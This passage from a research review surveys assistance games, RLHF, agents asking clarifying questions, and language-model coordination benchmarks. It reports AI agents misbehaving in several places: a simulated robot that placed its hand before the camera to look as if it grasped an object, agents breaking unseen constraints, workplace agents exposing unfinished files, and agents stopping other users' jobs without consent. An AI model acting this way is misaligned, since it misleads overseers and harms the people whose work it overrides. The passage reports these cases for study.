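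The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two models trained only on reward produced the worst. This is probably because an assistant learns from its training partner how to interpret a person's actions and how much work the person will leave for it. It becomes worse at interpreting actions if its partner builds unlike a person, and worse at judging its share of the work if its partner builds too fast or too slowly.

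However, piKL plans as if the other player will do nothing, so the simulated person never plans to leave a wall for the assistant or places a block mainly to show the assistant what to build.

### Sixteen people and three helpers

With the chosen piKL model, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed. The second was the same network fine-tuned on recordings of an experienced player helping people. These two assistants built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179.

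Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order and without knowing which helper was which. Average ratings of helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Helper | Rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
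| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody programmed this response, but it follows from treating the person's actions as evidence about the goal.

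The study is good evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine games of expert help, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for it. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they found hard to apply to single moves in the game. They propose training chat assistants through assistance games in future.

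Builders in the experiment always had a complete blueprint that never changed, whereas many people who want a house or a piece of software discover what they want as they go along. The assistant had also trained on other houses from the same collection, so it would be less prepared to help someone build a ship. The method also requires someone to supply realistic goals for training.

The reward counts blocks, so a misplaced doorstep matters as much as a hole in the roof. A real client would not weigh these mistakes equally, but the assistant cannot learn which matters more, because only the blueprint varies from person to person. All the recordings used for the clones and the piKL models came from 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. Testing with 16 later participants was fairer than testing with another clone, but the group was still small.

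The result seems to rest on this one study so far, and some of the 2026 theoretical work on assistance games deals with much smaller problems. Lazarski and Fisac's building task has only two possible goals. The running time of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms grows as a power of the number of possible preferences, so they would take too long to run with 10^400 preferences.

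## Language-model assistants and users' unstated goals, 2017 to 2026

Someone who asks a chat assistant for a short speech for a sister's wedding leaves out most of what would make the speech good. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can still write a plausible speech. Its training largely determines whether it asks about the sister first, and developers usually train it by scoring replies without modelling what each user wants.

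### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method for tasks that people can judge but not easily demonstrate, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
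2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict reward from all the comparisons so far.

The reward model's prediction of the person's choice is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and two options. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise −Σ log P(choice), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95 per cent.

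Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach new behaviours such as the backflip. Collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting errors in the reward model.

In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and it became the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. Raters compare replies to the same prompt instead of clips. The policy update in this form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, maximises

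E[ r(x, y) ] − λ D(π, π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x. D measures how far the policy π has moved from π₀, the model before this stage of training. The penalty discourages strange replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

### What one score leaves out

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. But in RLHF for chat assistants, raters state the preferences, and the user arrives after training ends. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer long ones. The reward model will score short answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same difference from raters who all slightly preferred short answers. Without the penalty term, the best policy gives everyone short answers.

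Rating single replies also discourages questions. Suppose the wedding speech should be either funny or serious, with equal probability. The right kind is worth 1 to the user, the wrong kind is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Guessing is then worth 0.5 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9. But a rater who sees only the first reply has to compare a finished speech with a question, and may well prefer the speech. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also partly blames training, which mainly teaches models to answer rather than to judge when to ask.

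Raters may also be unable to see whether an agent has done the task. OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 work described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers addressed this by adding visual cues that helped raters judge depth. An equivalent cue is harder to find for an agent that works through hundreds of files and then hands over a result.

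### Rewarding what a question leads to

One remedy is to have the assistant interview the user. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues prompted a language model to ask people about their preferences in areas such as content recommendation and moral judgement. The answers were often more informative than the instructions people wrote unaided, and people found that the interview took less effort. The questions also raised considerations they had not thought of.

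*CollabLLM* (2025) changes the reward so that a model can learn to ask by itself. It simulates ways in which the conversation might continue after each candidate reply and scores the complete conversations against the user's goal g:

reward for a reply = E[ R(conversation so far + reply + later turns | g) ]

In the wedding example, the assistant now gets credit for asking the question that led to a better speech. The same reasoning explains why Alice had a motive to teach Bob in an assistance game, but here it applies to the assistant.

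Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to help. Their method, CIGAsk, therefore rewards the two skills separately. A bonus or penalty at the end depends on whether the request was really ambiguous. Each question also earns

log P(correct answer | with the user's response) − log P(correct answer | without it)

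according to a fixed copy of the model. If the response raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 80 per cent, the question earns 1.39. If "Could you tell me more?" raises it only to 22 per cent, it earns 0.10.

A model that always asks for clarification would score perfectly on vague requests, so researchers also have to test it on clear ones. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. In 84 per cent of all cases, the agent decided correctly whether to ask.

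An assistant can also leave a decision to the user without asking a question. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment. The training requires only recorded text, with no ratings or inferred goal. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time (p = 0.015). It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them.

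### Users who don't say what they think

Training an assistant on whole conversations requires more conversations than real people could supply, so researchers use a second language model as the user. They give the goal to this simulated user but not to the assistant. The simplest simulator is an ordinary assistant model instructed to play a user, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found this a poor substitute for a model trained on real users' messages. Assistants did worse with the more realistic simulator, so scores obtained with an ordinary assistant model as the user are probably too high.

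Real users also keep some judgements to themselves, and a person who gets an incomplete answer may rephrase the request without complaining. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained simulators with 4 to 27 billion parameters on logs of real conversations. Before each message, the simulator writes the user's private reaction to the last reply and a numerical rating, which developers can use as a reward. The ratings give feedback on every turn, but they are a model's guess at what a person was thinking.

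### A conversation as an assistance game

Nobody can list all of a user's possible goals before a conversation, and the user may revise the goal during it. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposed "open-universe" assistance games, in which the assistant writes candidate goals in plain language, ranks them and updates the list as the user talks.

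Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a whole conversation as an assistance game and build an assistant, REVOIR, to play it. The state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far. The hidden θ is a written description of what the user wants, and the shared reward is the quality of the outcome minus the cost of reading and writing messages. At each turn, REVOIR does the following:

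1. A language model proposes a handful of possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. For each of several possible questions, it simulates the user's answer under the different intents, updates its belief and estimates how good its best action would then be.
3. It compares the best question with acting immediately, and takes the option with the higher value after costs.

Suppose Alice asks Bob for "the glasses", and Bob thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she means wine glasses. The right ones are worth 1 to her. Fetching wine glasses without asking is worth 0.6, while asking first subtracts 0.1 and is worth 0.9. But if Alice can send Bob back for the other glasses, and the second trip also subtracts 0.1, fetching wine glasses first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, so Bob should go without asking. Earlier methods assumed that the conversation ended once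 the assistant acted, so they did not account for such corrections.

Other methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty most, even if the answer would not change what the assistant does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested two such methods on ambiguous factual questions. Both answered about as accurately as REVOIR, one of them slightly more so, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason made it ask less, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer.

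In a simulated kitchen, the assistant had to cook for people with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. For new users, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences when it had examples of other users, and 49.5 per cent without them. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent, though it asked about five times as many as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR with examples, despite having more information.

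Unlike AssistanceZero, REVOIR needs no training, but it looks only one question ahead. In the kitchen, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. Language models simulated all the users. In 72 of 89 cases, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer, which is reasonable support for the simulator but does not replace a test with human users.

### What a missing detail costs

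In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how agents perform when a request omits information they need. They deleted one or two details from tasks that agents carry out with software tools, and gave the agents a simulated user who would supply those details if asked. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | Detail missing, nobody to ask | Detail missing, user available | Attempts in which it asked |
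|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The table exaggerates the harm from a typical omission because the researchers kept only tasks that the first three models could complete with full instructions, and in half of the altered tasks they left out details without which agents had always failed. The last two columns are more informative. They show that no model got back to its original score, although the user would have supplied the missing details if asked.

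Part of the reason may be how the models asked questions. A language model reviewed the questions and found problems with their quality in 97 per cent of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included any. The most common problem across models was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 gained the least per question on these tasks, but asking often helped it on a set of code repairs, where it asked in 81 per cent of attempts and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent of its attempts at the repairs and did not improve.

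How often a model asks questions varies with what it is told about the user, and from study to study. Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting there waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. On simulated office tasks, they found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87 per cent of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79 per cent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used tasks from the same source and reported 52 and 23 per cent respectively, with the first question coming about halfway through the work.

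It also matters what kind of information is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. They removed the goal, the context or the constraints from each of 48 tasks:

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, estimated with questions answered |
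|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so some tasks went unfinished because the agent sensibly stopped to ask. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that included a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. The gains are limited because agents seldom asked. They did so on about 9 to 11 per cent of the incomplete and ambiguous tasks in three of the harnesses and 27 per cent in the fourth.

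When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as many tasks as before but broke a rule in every one. An agent that never saw a ban on opening protected files, for example, could still have asked before opening them, so marking it down is less unfair than it may seem. A rater who checked only the finished work would have noticed nothing wrong, so training on such ratings would reinforce the violations.

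Research reports can hide a misunderstanding in a similar way. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write long answers. They collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final version added information missing from the first, most often the question's scope or a technical term. The team then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions.

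The reports met the original need less well when the questions were vaguer, but their citations were as accurate as before. The three agents, which included GPT-5.4 with search tools, usually gave no sign that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and continued. Those reports lost more quality than the others in three of four comparisons, possibly because agents mainly detect serious gaps.

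### Building software for a client

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and may put as many questions as it likes to a simulated client. It then has to build the software without further help. The work counts as a success only if it passes every test. For two of the models, the researchers also tried the tasks with no client and with the complete requirements:

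| Model | No client | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures in the first column are so low partly because the tests require particular input and output formats that an agent could hardly guess. Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss. The strongest of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 67 per cent of tasks after asking questions, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60 per cent, though the margins of error overlap. Every agent was instructed to clarify the important details, so these scores measure how well the models ask when told to and are weak evidence of whether they would ask unprompted.

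After the questions, Li and colleagues tested each agent's understanding separately from its code. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code met that requirement 86 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 34 to 68 per cent when its explanation was wrong. Agents still wrongly explained 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed.

Users often reveal what they want only as the work goes on. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user does this by inspecting the code and asking for changes. The best models recovered most of the user's goals, but they introduced bugs and forgot earlier requirements as feedback accumulated. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from real coding sessions. It also measures how much the user has to correct the agent, because two agents can produce the same program but take up very different amounts of the user's time.

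There is also some evidence from ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, which found that on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These counts do not measure how many of the questions were needed.

### An agent in the team chat

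An assistant at work may have many users at once, and their goals can conflict. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studies Team Agent, which more than 20 teams in a large technology company had added to their group chats. The agent could read shared documents, file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people without being asked. It wrote more than 11,000 responses over five months.

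In June and July 2026, three researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 employees from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. They chose some people who had good opinions of it and some who had bad ones, then grouped what they heard into themes. Interviews like these can uncover problems nobody had thought to measure and the reasons people give for them, but cannot establish how common a problem is or whether the teams got more done. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less, and several of the paper's other authors had developed it.

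Many of the complaints concerned things that colleagues know without being told. The agent treated old notes as current and commented on documents to point out contradictions that were only changes between successive drafts. These comments took many developers on one team away from their work one morning. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone asked an employee how a poster was coming along, the agent posted a link to the unfinished version. It had permission to open the file but did not know that the employee didn't want anyone to see the poster yet.

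The agent's help could also change how people treated each other. One employee noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues stayed silent because they assumed someone was dealing with it. After the agent privately criticised people's tone, some employees became guarded, and others moved sensitive conversations to chats without it. The agent also helped the team by finding a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the technical lead then approved the document.

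Participants wanted incompatible things from the agent. Some wanted it to challenge them when their work drifted off course, while others thought only a human manager should give such feedback. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. An assistance game with a single θ cannot represent such disagreements, and asking one team member would not settle them. Several participants thought the agent should earn its independence gradually. One team treated it like a new employee and gave it only low-risk tasks in the team's own chat, where they could correct its mistakes.

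## Language models as partners for strangers, 2023 to 2026

An agent trained by self-play learns a game only from its rewards, whereas a language model can read the rules. The language model has also been trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, so it might be able to predict what a stranger will do. *LLM-Coordination* (2023), by Saaket Agashe and colleagues, was an early test of this idea in Overcooked and Hanabi. Its best score in two-player Hanabi was 13.33 out of 25, and another group's language-model system reached 17.5 in 2026. Agents trained by self-play score about 24 when paired with copies of themselves. Both language-model systems also relied on software built for such games, which a stranger's agent would be unlikely to share.

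### Cat or dog

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested two kinds of agent in nine very small games, without the special software. A text agent reads the rules and the events so far, then chooses one action. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that plays both roles. The researchers told the agents that their scores would come from games with independent partners.

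One of the games was the pet game from off-belief learning. When her partner is a stranger, Alice should remove the barrier for a safe 5 points instead of using the light as a code and hoping for 10.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, but it chose "light on means cat" anyway to try for the higher score. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "light on means dog" was the natural convention, never considered declining to guess, and guessed wrong.

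GPT-5.2 did better as Alice, removing the barrier about 75 per cent of the time. When told that Bob was another copy of itself, it did so about 5 per cent of the time. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy in the original game, but they also played worse when told their partner was a copy.

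Code agents often relied on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog", so many programs matched the cat with whichever state of the light they put first. Some put "on" first, while others put "off" first because they treated off as 0 and on as 1, which gave the opposite code. An agent reading the rules in German might also reverse the animals, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Wording can also help strangers agree. In another game with two equally good codes, nearly all the code agents matched A with 1 and C with 2. They earned more than older methods, which ignore labels and take the safe option. But labels can conflict with rewards. In one game, one lever paid 1.01 and a big red arrow marked another. Following the arrow or choosing the higher reward would work if everyone used the same rule, but Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher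 reward.

Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers agree on a short general instruction for their agents, much as the designers in other-play agree on a training method. Their first version told agents to avoid any convention they could swap for an equivalent one. With this instruction, agents consistently removed the barrier. GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of the nine games, and Grok 4.1 Fast in six. However, in games where the players had to form a convention during play, the instruction made them keep choosing the safe option.

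Newer models were not reliably better at the pet game. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2 had. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove it more often.

### Programs for unknown partners

On 30 November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much better results in harder games. They used coding agents, which can run a program and revise it, whereas the earlier code agents had to write theirs in one go. Each run worked as follows:

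1. The language model received the rules and the objective, which was to score well with independently written programs.
2. It wrote a program that gave each player a private memory.
3. It tested the program with copies of itself, and logged each idea, the result and its reason for keeping or rejecting the change.
4. After at most two hours, it left the version that it expected to work best with unknown partners.
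5. The researchers paired this program with programs from other runs, for 1,024 games per pairing. The language model took no part in these games.

The model had no access to the internet, the game's source code or the other runs. The researchers also reworded the instructions for each run so that programs would not match merely because their prompts were identical.

The table gives average cross-play scores in Overcooked V2 between programs from six runs of the same model. The second column shows the best of six earlier methods, including other-play and fictitious co-play.

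| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

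The biggest gains were in the two test-time kitchens, where one player sees the recipe, the other has to cook it, and they must work out a code during the game. In the wide kitchen, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 231 with their own copies and 218 with each other. Agents trained by self-play averaged 194 with their own copies and −30 with each other.

In nine-card Yokai, where players have to remember the cards themselves, programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.5 when playing with each other, and those written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9. Other-play averaged 0, and pairs of people averaged 5.7.

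### How a program learns a partner's code

In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs for the simple test-time kitchen, the player who knows the recipe puts markers on a counter and keeps a probability for each way the cook might interpret them. When the cook starts a dish, the program multiplies an interpretation's probability by 0.98 if that interpretation predicted the ingredient the cook chose, and by 0.02 if it predicted the other ingredient. If there were only two interpretations, equally likely at first and predicting different ingredients, one dish would raise the probability of the one that predicted correctly to 98 per cent.

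Before each update, the program also mixes in 15 per cent of the starting probabilities. If the second dish contradicts the first, the other interpretation rises to 83 per cent. Ordinary Bayesian updating would leave the two equal, because it assumes that the cook never changes. If the markers change while food is in the pot and stay changed, the cook's half of the program infers that it has probably started the wrong dish.

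A program written by Claude Fable 5.1 can work with a partner without a signaling code. If it has food ready but has never received a usable signal, it leaves an empty plate on a shared counter. The partner, who can see the recipe, can then serve the right dish on it and hand it back.

Weaker models wrote less effective programs. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged only 8 and 4 in the test-time kitchens. Programs that the models tested and revised beat ones written in a single answer in 25 of 30 comparisons. But GPT-6 Astra's single-answer programs already beat the best earlier method in nine of ten settings, so its advantage does not depend on revision.

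### Hanabi with human conventions

A language model can read the conventions that Hanabi players publish. Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents the H-Group's beginner conventions. They then tested the agents' programs with the Will-Hanabi bot, which a member of the Hanabi community wrote to follow these conventions, and with the proxy humans from AH2AC2.

| Player | With itself | With other runs | With proxy humans | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
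|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

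The agents trained with a high entropy bonus had the best cross-play score in the table but the worst scores with both kinds of outside partner.

Reading the conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.87 to 20.25 but did not improve its score with the proxy humans. When the programs played with each other, they still scored several points below trained networks. Chirra and colleagues think this is because it is hard to write code that works out what a long history of hints implies about the hidden cards.

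Their hybrid method therefore trains a neural network by self-play and uses a finished program as a guide. Training minimises

self-play loss − 0.2 × log π(a_program | h)

where a_program is the action that the program would take after history h, and π is the network's probability for it. If the network gives that action a probability of 90 per cent, the penalty is 0.02. At 10 per cent, it is 0.46. The network can therefore depart from the program, but only where this improves its score enough to outweigh the penalty. The hybrid nearly matched the best networks in cross-play and scored 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot. That is more than the 21.05 that the bot scores with its own copy.

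### Why the programs agree

Separate runs of one model begin with the same knowledge and habits, which may lead them to the same conventions. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) found signs of this in a signalling game, where isolated copies of a model had to communicate through text without practice. Pairs of different models consistently did worse than pairs of copies. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, however, paired programs by different models scored higher than paired runs of the best earlier method. A single model's habits can't explain this result, although the different models have probably learned from much of the same text.

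The models' training data might also have included descriptions of the benchmarks. Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, describe their difficulties and draw their layouts. The two Claude models named all six kitchens, while GPT-6 Astra named none and could not describe any of the difficulties. No model drew any layout exactly. GPT-6 Astra's answers suggest that it did not recall ready-made solutions, but a model can use knowledge that it fails to state when asked.

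Results from two new kitchens are better evidence, because no published solutions existed for them. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 in these kitchens when paired with each other, while self-play agents averaged 31 and 36.

Prior knowledge probably mattered more in Hanabi. The models earned 83 to 89 per cent of the points for recall on questions about the H-Group's conventions. That may be why Claude Fable 5.1 played so much better with the Will-Hanabi bot than off-belief learning did, even when Claude received only the rules. The models got only 42 to 75 per cent on worked examples, so they recalled the conventions better than they applied them.

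Some of the success seems to come from reasoning about partners. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote programs that scored higher when paired with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The models had the same background knowledge in both cases, so that knowledge alone does not make their programs compatible. The models can write specialised codes or avoid them, depending on the objective.

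Claude Fable 5.1's log contains a more direct example. The model wrote test partners with different signalling habits, and some could not interpret its program's two-marker signal. It then changed the program to try another signal when the partner did nothing or added the wrong ingredient. Ordinary self-play would not have exposed the problem, because both players would have used the same signal.

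No live person played with any of these programs. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, all the partners were programs that coding agents had also written to work well with a stranger. A person might be slower or less consistent, or might not realise that a marker on a counter is a message. The Hanabi tests came closer to human play, but they still used bots. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

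### A separate agent for each user

The partners in these games also share a single reward. Agents that work for different people may have to divide something that all of their users want. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. They wrote 77 scenarios in four environments:

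- researchers sharing an overnight budget for running AI models
- developers trying to get code tested and merged before a release
- patients seeking urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic
- groups placing a food order or booking a trip together

The table shows results for two models when the agents in a team could message each other. The first two rows give the value the team achieved as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way for them got a new one.

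| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as to order only a side dish. The coordinator met it about twice as often as the teams did.

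A coordinator has the advantage of seeing every request, but missing information does not explain the whole gap. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's teams often failed to book the patient in time. In 80 per cent of those failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

In the shared-budget environment, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a high score could hide behaviour that users would object to.

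Group orders often went wrong because the agent placing the order acted before the special request reached it. This happened in a third to a half of cases, although the request had nearly always been sent to that agent. *Worse Together* reran failed orders and bookings with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the block. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference.

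A lead did help with the shared budget. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. For merging code, it was enough to tell the agents which changes mattered most and to drop the last one. In the clinic, telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from relatives raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams to 95 per cent.

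That is well above the coordinator's 84 per cent, but the coordinator had not received the extra instructions. The result shows that the team's failures were fixable, but it doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator. Someone also has to appoint the lead or write the instructions, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may have done so when different people's agents happen to meet in a shared workspace.

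Sharing a goal does not guarantee good teamwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one working alone.
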